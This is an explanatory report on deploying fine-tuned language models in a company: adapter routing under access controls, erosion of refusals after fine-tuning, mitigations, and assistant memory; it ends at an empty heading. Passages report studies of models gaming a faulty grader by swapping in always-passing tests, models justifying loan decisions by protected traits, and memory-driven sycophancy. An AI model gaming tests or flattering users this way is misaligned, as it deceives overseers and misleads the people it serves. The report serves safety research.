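The permission filter runs before anything ranks the documents, so adapters the user isn't permitted to use are never included in the sum of adapters. On two datasets, the system matched or exceeded leading methods for mixing adapters, without training a router. Huawei's code can keep all the adapters in memory or load them on demand. Loading on demand saves memory but makes answers slower.

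The weights are closer together than the scores may suggest. If the pay adapter scores 0.8 and the handbook adapter 0.5, the softmax function gives the pay adapter $e^{0.8}/(e^{0.8}+e^{0.5})$, or 57%, and the handbook adapter 43%. Unless the operator rescales the scores first, even a poor match gets a large weight, so excluding irrelevant adapters depends largely on the threshold.

### Choosing adapters by the size of their output

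*SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) avoids training a router across collections, because someone with access to the router might extract information about the restricted data. An adapter tends to produce larger outputs for text that resembles its training data, so as the model processes a request, the software compares the lengths of the adapters' output vectors, $\|B_i A v\|$, and applies the adapter with the best score.

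Computing every output in full would be slow, so SEQR makes two changes. All adapters share one matrix $A$, which training leaves at its random starting values, and the software computes $z = Av$ once for all of them. Before deployment, it also splits each $B_i$ into $Q_i R_i$. The columns of $Q_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so $Q_i^\top Q_i$ is the identity matrix, and $R_i$ has only $r$ rows and $r$ columns. Multiplying by $Q_i$ does not change a vector's length:

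$$\|B_i z\|^2 = z^\top R_i^\top Q_i^\top Q_i R_i z = \|R_i z\|^2$$

The software can therefore rank the adapters using the small matrices alone. For 1,000 adapters of rank 8 in a model 4,096 numbers wide, this takes about $1{,}000 \times 8^2 = 64{,}000$ operations, compared with 66 million to compute the full outputs. Arrow, an older approximation, takes 4 million operations and found the adapter with the largest output for only 16% of tokens. Sharing $A$ also roughly halves storage, since each adapter stores $8 \times 4{,}096 + 64 = 32{,}832$ numbers per matrix instead of 65,536.

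Leaving $A$ random matters for confidentiality as well as speed. If $A$ were trained on all the collections, every user's answers would depend on the pay file through $A$.

Raw lengths turned out to be misleading, because one adapter produced the largest average output on every dataset. SEQR therefore subtracts each adapter's average length on its own training data, $\mu_i$, and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma_i$:

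$$s_i = \frac{\|R_i z\| - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose the pay adapter gives a length of 9 where its average is 8, the handbook adapter gives 5 where its average is 3, and both standard deviations are 1. The scores are 1 and 2, so the handbook adapter is chosen despite its smaller output. Fleshman and Van Durme prove that their small matrices identify the adapter with the largest raw output, but their finished method chooses by the adjusted score. Neither a large output nor a high score shows that an adapter is useful or that the user is permitted to use it, so the operator has to remove the adapters the user is not cleared for before scoring begins.

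On ten language tasks with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, SEQR kept an average of 93.5% of the accuracy that the right adapter would have given. Arrow kept 90.9%, and averaging all ten adapters kept 67.5%. LAG, which uses Arrow to make a shortlist, kept 92.9%, but its difference from SEQR was not statistically significant. The random $A$ barely reduced accuracy compared with ordinary adapters.

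### One question from two employees

Suppose Alice and Bob both ask what the company pays a senior engineer, and the company uses a system like AC-LoRA.

Alice's login gives her access to the handbook and pay collections. The search finds close matches in the pay file and weaker ones in the handbook's chapter on salaries, and the software loads both adapters with the weights from the earlier example. Her answer draws on the actual figures. If the search had wrongly ranked the handbook higher, her answer would have been vaguer.

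Bob's login gives him access to the handbook and engineering collections. The handbook's salary chapter is now the best match, and the engineering manual falls below the threshold. The system doesn't use the pay adapter, so his answer can contain only the general policy, public knowledge or invented information. The model could well invent a salary, since Deng's per-user adapters rarely indicated that they lacked a fact. An invented salary could cause trouble in the office, but it would reveal nothing about the pay file.

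Separate adapters protect data only if the permission lookup is correct. If an administrator puts Bob in the personnel group by mistake, the software loads the pay adapter for him, giving him access to everything in that collection. The lookup needs the same care as the access control lists themselves.

When Alice asks the assistant to write to Bob, the software should load only the adapters that both may use, in this case the handbook adapter. This improves on the models in the previous section, where no fine-tuned model suited both people.

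### Letting a trained component decide

Other designs rely on a trained component to decide what to reveal. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) slightly alters each query according to who is asking, and trains the model to produce sensitive information only when the alteration marks an authorised user. One set of weights holds all the information, and only the model's training prevents Bob from getting at the contents of the pay file.

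Khan's *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* also keeps one tuned model but adds a secret key for each role. If the key is wrong or missing, the system scrambles the model's internal state just before the model chooses a token, and returns a fixed blocking message. The scrambling is ordinary arithmetic, so no prompt wording can bypass it. But a valid key restores the state of a model that serves several roles, so keeping those roles apart still seems to depend on training.

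*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, a system that comes closer to separate adapters. It trains a revealing adapter on the raw documents and a defended one on the same documents with personal details masked or otherwise protected. An authorised request begins with a secret key, which a private version of the tokeniser turns into a single token. A small neural network, the gate, reads the model's internal state at that position and selects one adapter. The software then removes the key and generates the answer. If the key is missing or wrong, the gate should select the defended adapter.

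A language model computes its state at each position only from that position and the ones before it, so text that comes after the key, whether from the user or a document, cannot affect the gate. Shaaban and Elmahallawy report that the gate was correct in every one of their tests and added less than 4% to response time. The models predicted private text about as well as an unprotected model when given the key, and leaked substantially less personal information without it, though masking does not guarantee that nothing leaks.

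The gate's only input is the first token, so an operator can test it on every token in the vocabulary. Shaaban and Elmahallawy searched the vocabulary for tokens that the gate nearly misclassified as keys and added them to the training data. But a program that compares the key with a stored list would choose the same adapter without any risk of misclassification, so it is hard to see why a company that controls its own server would use a neural network for this. A stolen key gives access to the revealing adapter until the operator revokes it, which is fairly easy because it requires only replacing the key and retraining the gate.

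| Design | Are restricted weights part of an uncleared user's computation? | What stands in the way | What a wrong decision exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdapterSwap, Permissioned LLMs, AC-LoRA, and SEQR behind a permission filter | No | An ordinary permission check | Nothing restricted if the router errs, a whole collection if the permission check does |
| LOCKET | No, as long as the gate chooses correctly | A trained gate that reads a key | Everything in the revealing adapter |
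| K-OTG | Yes | A key, and scrambling without it | Potentially anything the tuned model learned |
| sudoLLM | Yes | The model's training | Whatever the model knows that bears on the query |

For the salary file, the company should choose from the first row. A trained component can still be useful within a collection, for example to mask home addresses in answers to people cleared to read the documents but who rarely need that detail. A permitted adapter can also weaken the model's refusals, and permission checks won't prevent this.

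### What the routing reveals

AC-LoRA has an optional feature that undermines its separation between document collections. When the best match for a request is in a collection the user isn't allowed to read, the system notifies the user that more relevant information may exist. To do this, it has to search the restricted documents too.

For many collections, such a hint is harmless and lets an employee know to ask for access. But if Bob asks whether his department is closing and the hint appears because of the reorganisation plan, he learns that a document on the subject probably exists. If the hint doesn't appear when he asks about other departments, he can guess that the document is about his. The system never used the plan's adapter to answer him, but what he saw still depended on the plan's contents.

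The company could switch the hint off for sensitive collections, or show everybody the same standing notice that some documents are restricted. Any visible trace of routing needs the same caution, such as a list of considered adapters or an error message that names one the user can't access. The software should compute everything the user sees only from collections that user is permitted to access.

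### Questions that need two collections

Charlie is allowed to read everything, so he might ask how much severance the company would owe if it closed a department. The reorganisation plan lists who would leave and the pay file shows what they earn, but neither adapter was trained on both facts.

*When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* studies this problem with artificial two-step questions, among other tasks. Both averaging adapters and selecting between them often failed to combine knowledge from logically separate datasets, especially when little of the relevant material was in the base model's pretraining data. Reuse worked better when the datasets shared a solution pattern, such as a reasoning template or reusable code. The severance question has no such advantage, because the link between the two files is a list of names that was not in the base model's pretraining data.

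Permission to use two adapters therefore does not guarantee that the assistant can answer a question about both. A Union adapter for Charlie would at least have trained on both files, but a model that learns two facts separately may still be unable to connect them. Retrieval is simpler because the search software can place the relevant passages from both files in Charlie's context, where he can also check the sums.

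### Deletion and changed permissions

Suppose a rejected candidate asks the company to delete a pay offer. If only the pay adapter was trained on that offer, the company can retrain that adapter on the remaining documents and leave the others alone. AdapterSwap (Fleshman et al.) tested this with Llama-2. After retraining, perplexity on the deleted pages rose from 1.8 to 11.9, close to the level for a user without access. Retraining one adapter was up to 80 times less work than training on the whole dataset again. Splitting a collection into smaller parts makes each deletion faster and keeps total training time about the same. However, it gives the router more adapters to choose from.

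Merging makes deletion more complicated. If the company has merged the pay adapter into one for Alice and another for Charlie, both contain traces of the offer. The company can't subtract the offer from either merged adapter, because averaging mixed the collections and the decomposition discarded part of the result. It has to keep the original adapters, retrain the pay adapter and repeat both mergers. Under Union, it has to retrain Alice's and Charlie's adapters from the documents. Traces also remain in the document's embedding in AC-LoRA's search index, in the averages that SEQR computed from the training data, and in AdapterSwap's retriever if the offer was among its samples.

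When permissions change, the company has to take the same steps as with a single shared model, but they disrupt less of the system. If Dana moves to sales, she loses the engineering adapter and keeps the handbook adapter. If Charlie restricts one chapter of the engineering manual to himself, the company has to withdraw only the engineering adapter from Bob and Dana. They can use retrieval from the remaining chapters until the company has trained a replacement.

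## Fine-tuning without losing refusals and rule-following

Even an adapter that Alice is permitted to use can make the model less secure. Training on harmless letters or support tickets can weaken both the refusals developers trained into the weights and the model's obedience to the operator's rules in the system prompt. Researchers have often measured the loss of refusals but rarely the loss of obedience.

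### How much refusal models lose

Qi, Zeng and colleagues first showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a frontier model on an ordinary instruction dataset with no harmful examples made it comply with more harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Later studies found the same effect in many open models, but its size varies greatly. In a 2024 policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) warned developers and policymakers about a trade-off between customisation and safety.

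Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, trained LoRA adapters for four small models on harmless data, going through each dataset once. They then measured the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. Of the 16 combinations of model and data, 15 refused less than before:

| Change in refusal rate (percentage points) | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
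|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Training on code cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78% to 14% but hardly changed Qwen3-4B's. An operator therefore can't use the subject of the data alone to predict how much a model's refusal rate will fall.

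Fine-tuning on everyday business data can do just as much damage. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes models of up to eight billion parameters trained on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. On average, strong refusals fell from 42.6% to below 10%. The damage was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal details, so removing those details may improve safety as well as privacy.

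Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, found much smaller effects. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general, engineering, legal and cybersecurity data, and on two openly harmful datasets for comparison, stopping each run at the same training loss. Three automated attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time on average against the original model, 20.0 to 21.7% after training on harmless data, and 42.5% or 61.7% after training on harmful data. The results move in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests that the researchers used about 80 test requests. If so, the largest increase from harmless data, 5 points for one of the attacks, is only four requests, which is weak evidence of a real change.

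### Cases where safety improved

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that earlier studies chose their training settings almost arbitrarily, which makes their results hard to compare. They propose fine-tuning for a stated, measurable goal, such as accuracy on maths problems, and judging safety at the settings that best achieve it. A company would probably use those settings.

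In one study, researchers trained four models on five datasets, with four LoRA configurations each, and tested the resulting models with 1,840 unsafe requests. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. The share of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for the most accurate version of Qwen-3-4B after maths training, but rose from 9.4% to 17.1% for Llama-3.2-1B after training on yes-or-no reading questions. It generally changed little for the two models with eight billion parameters.

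Some of the apparent damage to safety came from how it was measured. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3-4B often answered safety questions with a single letter too, and Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The model's 48.7% harmfulness score after this training therefore partly reflects a loss of coherence. Results also depended on the test used. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another.

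Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, found the same disagreement across 100 models, including widely used medical and legal models. Many improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

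Fine-tuning on general instructions can raise or lower the same model's refusal rate. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on 5,000 general instructions, and its refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 82% to 95%. In the table above, general instructions lowered the same model's refusal rate by 44 points. The two experiments used different instructions and tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that even trivial changes in the set-up can noticeably shift safety scores. An approver therefore needs a test of the particular adapter, because the base model's safety score is a poor predictor of the adapted model's.

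### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

One explanation is that safety training changes the weights in only a few directions, and later training easily overwrites these changes. There is some evidence that refusals depend on very few directions. In a demonstration on a small Qwen model, Seth and colleagues removed a single direction from the model's activations, and it no longer refused any of the four test requests.

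*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares ordinary models with pruned ones, from which the researchers had removed weights involved in producing harmful answers. After training on harmless general instructions, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.300 for harmfulness and the pruned one 0.036. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly gives access to an existing ability to produce harmful answers. However, pruning reduced the score by only 32% for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 88% for Llama.

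Even if refusals depend on a few directions, other behaviours may depend on them too. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* found that safety can't be separated from general learning by isolating such directions. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) found a similar overlap in training data. Most of the examples that improved a model's answers to medical exam questions also affected its scores for truthfulness and bias. The paper's method of selecting training data reduced those side effects but also reduced medical accuracy somewhat.

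Another explanation is that some harmless data resembles harmful data. Earlier work cited by Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that individual harmless examples can do unusually large damage. Similarity of subject does not explain much, though. In the *Accidental Vulnerability* experiments, legal and cybersecurity data each raised the average attack success rate by 2.9 points. Booking support data has nothing to do with crime, yet it nearly eliminated strong refusals. These datasets may resemble harmful ones in that almost every request gets a helpful answer. That would fit the small effect of maths problems, whose answers look little like replies to everyday requests, but none of these experiments isolated this factor.

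Forgetting is a simpler explanation, but it doesn't fit two findings well. A model that practises only new tasks may lose what it doesn't practise, but if this loss were general, other abilities should decline too. When Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its refusal rate on one test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, but its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%. Plain forgetting should also cause a steady decline, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. They do not know why the models recovered.

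Training settings partly explain why some fine-tuned models lose more safety than others. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) found that poorly chosen settings often caused losses that people had considered unavoidable.

### How a habit spreads between system prompts

These explanations concern what training does to the weights, but the system prompt used during training also matters. For example, OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for using metaphors about creatures while it was in a "nerdy" persona, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations that did not use that persona. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such cases.

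One proposal is that a model has a default persona, its usual way of answering when it gets no special instructions. Other system prompts produce local personas, which the default persona still influences. If the training prompt produces behaviour close to the default, training changes what the personas share, and the new habit spreads to other prompts. The habit tends to stay with the training prompt if that prompt produces very different behaviour.

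To test this, Zhao and colleagues taught two models four habits under each of 15 system prompts, giving 120 fine-tuned models. The habits were mentioning goblins, reasoning more briefly, agreeing with wrong solutions and exploiting faulty tests. They defined the narrowness of a habit as

$$\Delta = B(\text{training prompt}) - \text{mean of } B(\text{other prompts})$$

where $B$ is how often or how strongly the habit appears. Prompts that explicitly ask for the habit do not count. For example, Llama-3.1-8B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others, so the narrowness was only 9.6 points.

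Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default. For each prompt, they ran the model on 10,000 web texts, averaged its activations at the last input token, and compared the result with the average when no system prompt was added. Prompts that moved the model further from its default gave narrower habits, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

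An intervention gave stronger evidence than the correlations. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model under a "playful mentor" prompt to answer web texts as it would with no system prompt, which brought that prompt's persona close to the default. They then taught the model to exploit faulty tests under the playful prompt, and the habit spread completely beyond that prompt, with a narrowness of −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first step.

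Earlier training can have the same effect unintentionally. Teaching a model about goblins with no system prompt reduced the narrowness of an unrelated habit it learned later, agreeing with wrong solutions, from 20.7 to 7.4. So if the company first fine-tuned a shared model without a system prompt and then trained Alice's adapter on it, her letter style might spread further than expected. Zhao and colleagues tested only two small models with fixed system prompts, and they present distance from the default as a rough guide to which habits will spread more.

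### Obedience to the operator's rules

After fine-tuning, a model can still refuse to help with bombs but start ignoring a company rule about second approvers. The usual refusal tests would not detect this because they contain harmful requests but no company rules. Seth and colleagues also tested whether their models followed instructions, but they used a general benchmark of formatting and similar requirements that did not include conflicts between a user and an operator.

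Zhao and colleagues provide the closest measurement. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems, using a faulty grader that let the model replace the real test with one that always passed. Before training, the model never submitted a wrong solution with such a fake test. Afterwards, it did so in 53.6% of answers, even when the system prompt explicitly banned cheating. The problems were harmless but the grader rewarded cheating, so this result does not show that training on ordinary letters would have the same effect.

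In another experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained without a system prompt to accept harmful requests. Adding a system prompt that told it to refuse reduced acceptance from 100% to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. This training was openly harmful, but it shows that restoring a rule in the system prompt may not fully undo behaviour learned in training.

A case study by Seth and colleagues is closer to ordinary business use. They fine-tuned an assistant for assessing credit risk on 1,035 loan decisions. Its general refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but it no longer refused any requests designed to provoke discrimination. The share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected characteristic rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The original model had already failed most of these tests, but a lender who looked only at the general refusal rate would have missed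 the change.

Direct evidence about injected instructions is even scarcer. Seth and colleagues did not test instructions hidden in documents. Mu and colleagues measured resistance to prompt injection, but in models they had trained to obey the system prompt, not in models fine-tuned on harmless personal data. An operator who fine-tunes on letters or support tickets therefore has few published measurements to rely on and has to test whether the model still obeys the system prompt and resists injected instructions.

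### Training more gently

The cheapest remedy is to adjust the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the batch size and the number of steps. Kwak and colleagues reduced the share of unsafe answers, which had been 16%, by choosing these settings well. This needs no extra data or special software, but the company has to pay for several training runs and test each result.

In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmfulness was usually higher after the first or second training pass than after the fifth. Stopping early could therefore give the company an adapter that is both less accurate and less safe. It makes more sense to save a copy after each pass and test them all.

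A smaller rank may also help. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* found that misalignment in Gemma3-4B rose steadily with rank, though the training data was harmful. A low rank is a reasonable starting point for Alice's letters, but not a reliable protection.

### Adding examples of the old behaviour

If fine-tuning makes a model lose behaviours that are missing from the training data, the company can add examples of them. The base model can write the examples of general behaviour. Zhao and colleagues took answers the base model gave without an added system prompt and mixed them into the data used to train a habit of mentioning goblins. In Qwen3-4B, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 62.7%.

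Somebody has to write or check examples that apply the operator's rules correctly. A set for the second-approver rule might include a payment of 6,000 euros, where the assistant asks for approval, and one of 4,000 euros, where it goes ahead. Without examples like the second, the model could learn to ask every time. If Bob had trimmed the confirmations out of his training answers, the company would need to put them back before training.

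Not every method of adding safety data works well. Seth and colleagues found that several methods they compared barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, including Lisa, which alternates between training on the user's data and on safety data.

### Penalising departures from the base model

The company can also add a penalty that grows as the adapted model's answers move away from the base model's:

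$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\phi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{c,x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(y \mid c,x)\,\|\,p_{\theta+\phi}(y \mid c,x)\right)\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\phi$ is the adapter's change to the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The prompts $c$ and requests $x$ in the second term can differ from those in the training data.

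Suppose the base model asks for confirmation before a payment 95% of the time and the adapted model does so 60% of the time. Counting only those two outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.60} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.40} \approx 0.33$$

If the adapted model still asked 94% of the time, the divergence would be about 0.001, so training would do almost nothing to correct the difference.

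The choice of $c$ matters a great deal. If the penalty applies under the training prompt, it also resists the behaviour the company wants to teach. Zhao and colleagues instead apply it under the default prompt and train on the task under another, a method they call persona-preserving regularisation. They compared it with the usual penalty on the programming problems with the faulty grader:

| Training method | Correct solutions, training prompt | Cheating, training prompt | Cheating, prompt that forbids it |
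|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without a penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| Usual penalty, under the training prompt | 40.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Both penalties stopped almost all the cheating, but the usual one also prevented much of the improvement. For this experiment, Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of the two distributions in the KL term so that it averages over the adapted model's own answers. This makes the penalty large when the model starts producing something the base model almost never would, such as a newly discovered shortcut.

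The main drawback is the added computation, because training has to run both the base model and the adapted one on the extra requests. A company could also apply the penalty under its own system prompt, using requests about payments and confidential files. Zhao and colleagues did not test that use, and it would preserve only the rule-following that the base model already had.

### SafeLoRA and SaLoRA

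SafeLoRA corrects an adapter after training. It needs two versions of the same matrix, one from the model's original pretraining and one from after its developers had trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The difference between them defines a safety subspace, the directions in which that later training moved the weights. Let $P$ be the projection onto this subspace and $\Delta W = BA$ the adapter's change. Then

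$$\Delta W' = \begin{cases} P\,\Delta W & \text{if } \cos(\Delta W, P\,\Delta W) < \tau \\ \Delta W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cosine measures how closely the two changes point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a threshold. If a change has only two numbers, $(3, 4)$, and the safety subspace is the first axis, the projection is $(3, 0)$ and the cosine is $3/5 = 0.6$. With $\tau = 0.7$, SafeLoRA would keep $(3, 0)$ and discard the 4, which might have held part of the new skill.

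Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA. Each cell gives accuracy on the task, then the share of harmful answers:

| Model and task | Before training | Most accurate LoRA | Most accurate SafeLoRA | Safest SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
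| Qwen-3-8B, maths | 44.4% / 6.8% | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% | 71.0% / 5.1% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

On maths, SafeLoRA reduced harmful answers with little or no loss of accuracy, provided the operator chose the more accurate version. On science questions, that version was both less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA. The method needs no extra data or further training, so a company can easily try it, but only if the developer has published the weights from before safety training.

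During training, SaLoRA keeps the adapter's change perpendicular to directions that are important for safety, to try to preserve the model's internal response to harmful requests. In the test by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. Qwen3-4B refused 99% with either method. Because ordinary LoRA did so little damage in this test, the results give little evidence of how much SaLoRA would help with data that causes a large loss of refusals.

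Both methods assume that safety can be separated geometrically from the new skill. Evidence suggests that the two don't separate cleanly, which may explain SafeLoRA's uneven results. Neither comparison tested whether models obeyed an operator's rules.

### Repairing a finished adapter

Seth and colleagues compared three other approaches on the same models and tests. Task Arithmetic adds a precomputed change that makes the model refuse more, which takes seconds. SafeGrad alters the fine-tuning itself, so the company has to train again. NPO trains the finished model away from a list of harmful answers. These are the refusal rates:

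| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | After | Task Arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The quick repair was enough for mild damage, but slower methods did better when the damage was greater. Several of the resulting refusal rates are well above the original. That could mean better safety or a model that refuses too readily, so the company should also test the model on harmless requests that sound alarming.

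A repair can also do harm if it is applied too strongly. For the medical assistant, Task Arithmetic at full strength reduced refusals from 57.5% to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%. At one-fifth strength, it raised refusals to 72.0% and left accuracy almost unchanged. SafeMerge, which adjusts the model layer by layer, reached the same refusal rate with slightly higher accuracy, in about four seconds.

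*SafeGene* (2026) puts the repair into a reusable adapter instead. Across five model families and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and adding the adapter lowered it to 28.4% with no loss of task accuracy. This could suit a company with many adapters, but it would have to check that the repair still works when its software loads several of them together.

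### Choosing the system prompt for training

The system prompt is easy to change, and the persona experiments suggest avoiding a generic one such as "You are a helpful assistant" when a habit should not spread to other contexts. The drawback of a specific prompt is that the software must use it again later for the habit to appear reliably.

Inoculation prompting instead asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, in the hope that it won't appear when later prompts don't ask for it. On the programming problems, this reduced cheating only to between 23 and 45%, depending on the later prompt, and lost most of the accuracy gain. A company would also have to know in advance which unwanted behaviour to name.

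For Alice's letters, the company could combine several of the cheaper measures:

1. Remove pay offers and unnecessary personal details from the letters.
2. Train at a low rank under a specific letter-drafting prompt that includes the company's rules for letters.
3. Mix in answers from the base model under the assistant's ordinary system prompt, including correct responses to payment requests.
4. Save a copy after each pass through the data.
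5. Compare each copy with the base model on harmful requests, on the company's written rules, and on harmless documents with a planted instruction.
6. Let Alice choose the style she prefers from the copies that pass.

If no copy passes, the company can fall back on retrieved letters.

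## Deciding what the assistant may remember about a user

Bob may never need an adapter, but the assistant will build up notes about him if the company turns on saved memory. He can read and correct these notes, which he couldn't do with memories trained into the weights. But the notes reach the model in the same stream of text as the operator's rules, and even an accurate note can do harm in the wrong conversation.

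### Who writes the memories

Assistants seem to save most memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied data that 80 regular ChatGPT users had requested under European privacy law and donated. It traced 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of these users, to the messages that triggered them. Only 84, or 4%, followed a message with wording such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detectable request. Tech Times UK pointed out in *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) that this does not show that users lacked memory controls.

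Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not save sensitive details such as health information unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues nevertheless found health information in the ChatGPT memories of 35% of participants. About half of all entries recorded something psychological, usually a wish or goal. GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators on the legal categories of personal data only 74% of the time, so the figures on sensitive data are approximate.

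GPT-4o also judged whether the entries were accurate, rating 77% as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Some entries may have looked unsupported because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. The paper also reports that, on average, 84% of an entry's words appear somewhere in the user's history, but an entry could score well on this measure and still turn a remark about one invoice into a general habit.

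### When the software loads them

Some assistants add the whole list of memories to every conversation, while others search for relevant ones. Searching does not reliably keep irrelevant memories out. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test questions for 20 users with long conversation histories. In one test, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between two web protocols. The memory systems usually returned memories even when none were relevant. On questions like this, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references. It scored 77.6 with plain retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a system that organises and summarises memories. Across all the tests, adding memory lowered scores by 26.2 to 61.1%.

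*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a user profile, with retrieved conversations, and with both. On a similar measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.3 with retrieved conversations but only 26.5 with a profile. Retrieval probably looks much safer here than in OP-Bench because a router first decided whether the question needed memory. The profile was always in the context.

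A model also uses background information better when less of it is loaded. In *Long Context, Less Focus*, Gu (2026) asked models to choose the option that best matched a user's request and preferences. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 66.4% of the time with about 1,000 tokens of background and 49.0% with 128,000.

### How memories change an answer

An irrelevant personal detail in an answer may only annoy the user, but it becomes a leak if someone else reads it. If Alice asks for a letter to a supplier and the draft mentions her medical appointment, private information could leave the company. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for a related failure, in which a memory about one subject distorts an answer about another. The median model failed 53% of these tests. The worst combination was memories about education affecting answers about health.

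PersistBench also tests for sycophancy, defined as siding with the user's saved beliefs when the question calls for a neutral answer. The median failure rate was 97.8%. Some memories described the user as an expert, and the models often deferred to that description. An assistant with a note that Bob "knows the finance rules" might likewise accept his account of them.

Both rates are higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail and counted a test as failed if any of three answers failed. If the three answers to a question fail independently, a rate of 53% could mean that as few as 22% of individual answers failed, since $1 - 0.78^3 \approx 0.53$. For sycophancy, the corresponding minimum is 72%.

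Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that saved preferences cause sycophancy. When they reversed the preference in a user's profile but kept the question the same, 94.8% of the answers switched sides.

Memory can also make a model more willing to accept false claims about the past. In OP-Bench, Hu and colleagues asked about plausible events that were missing from the user's history. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these claims fell from 68.5 without memory to between 22.2 and 26.8 with it. The assistant might therefore believe Bob if he wrongly says it already has Charlie's approval on record.

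### How harmless facts excuse a harmful request

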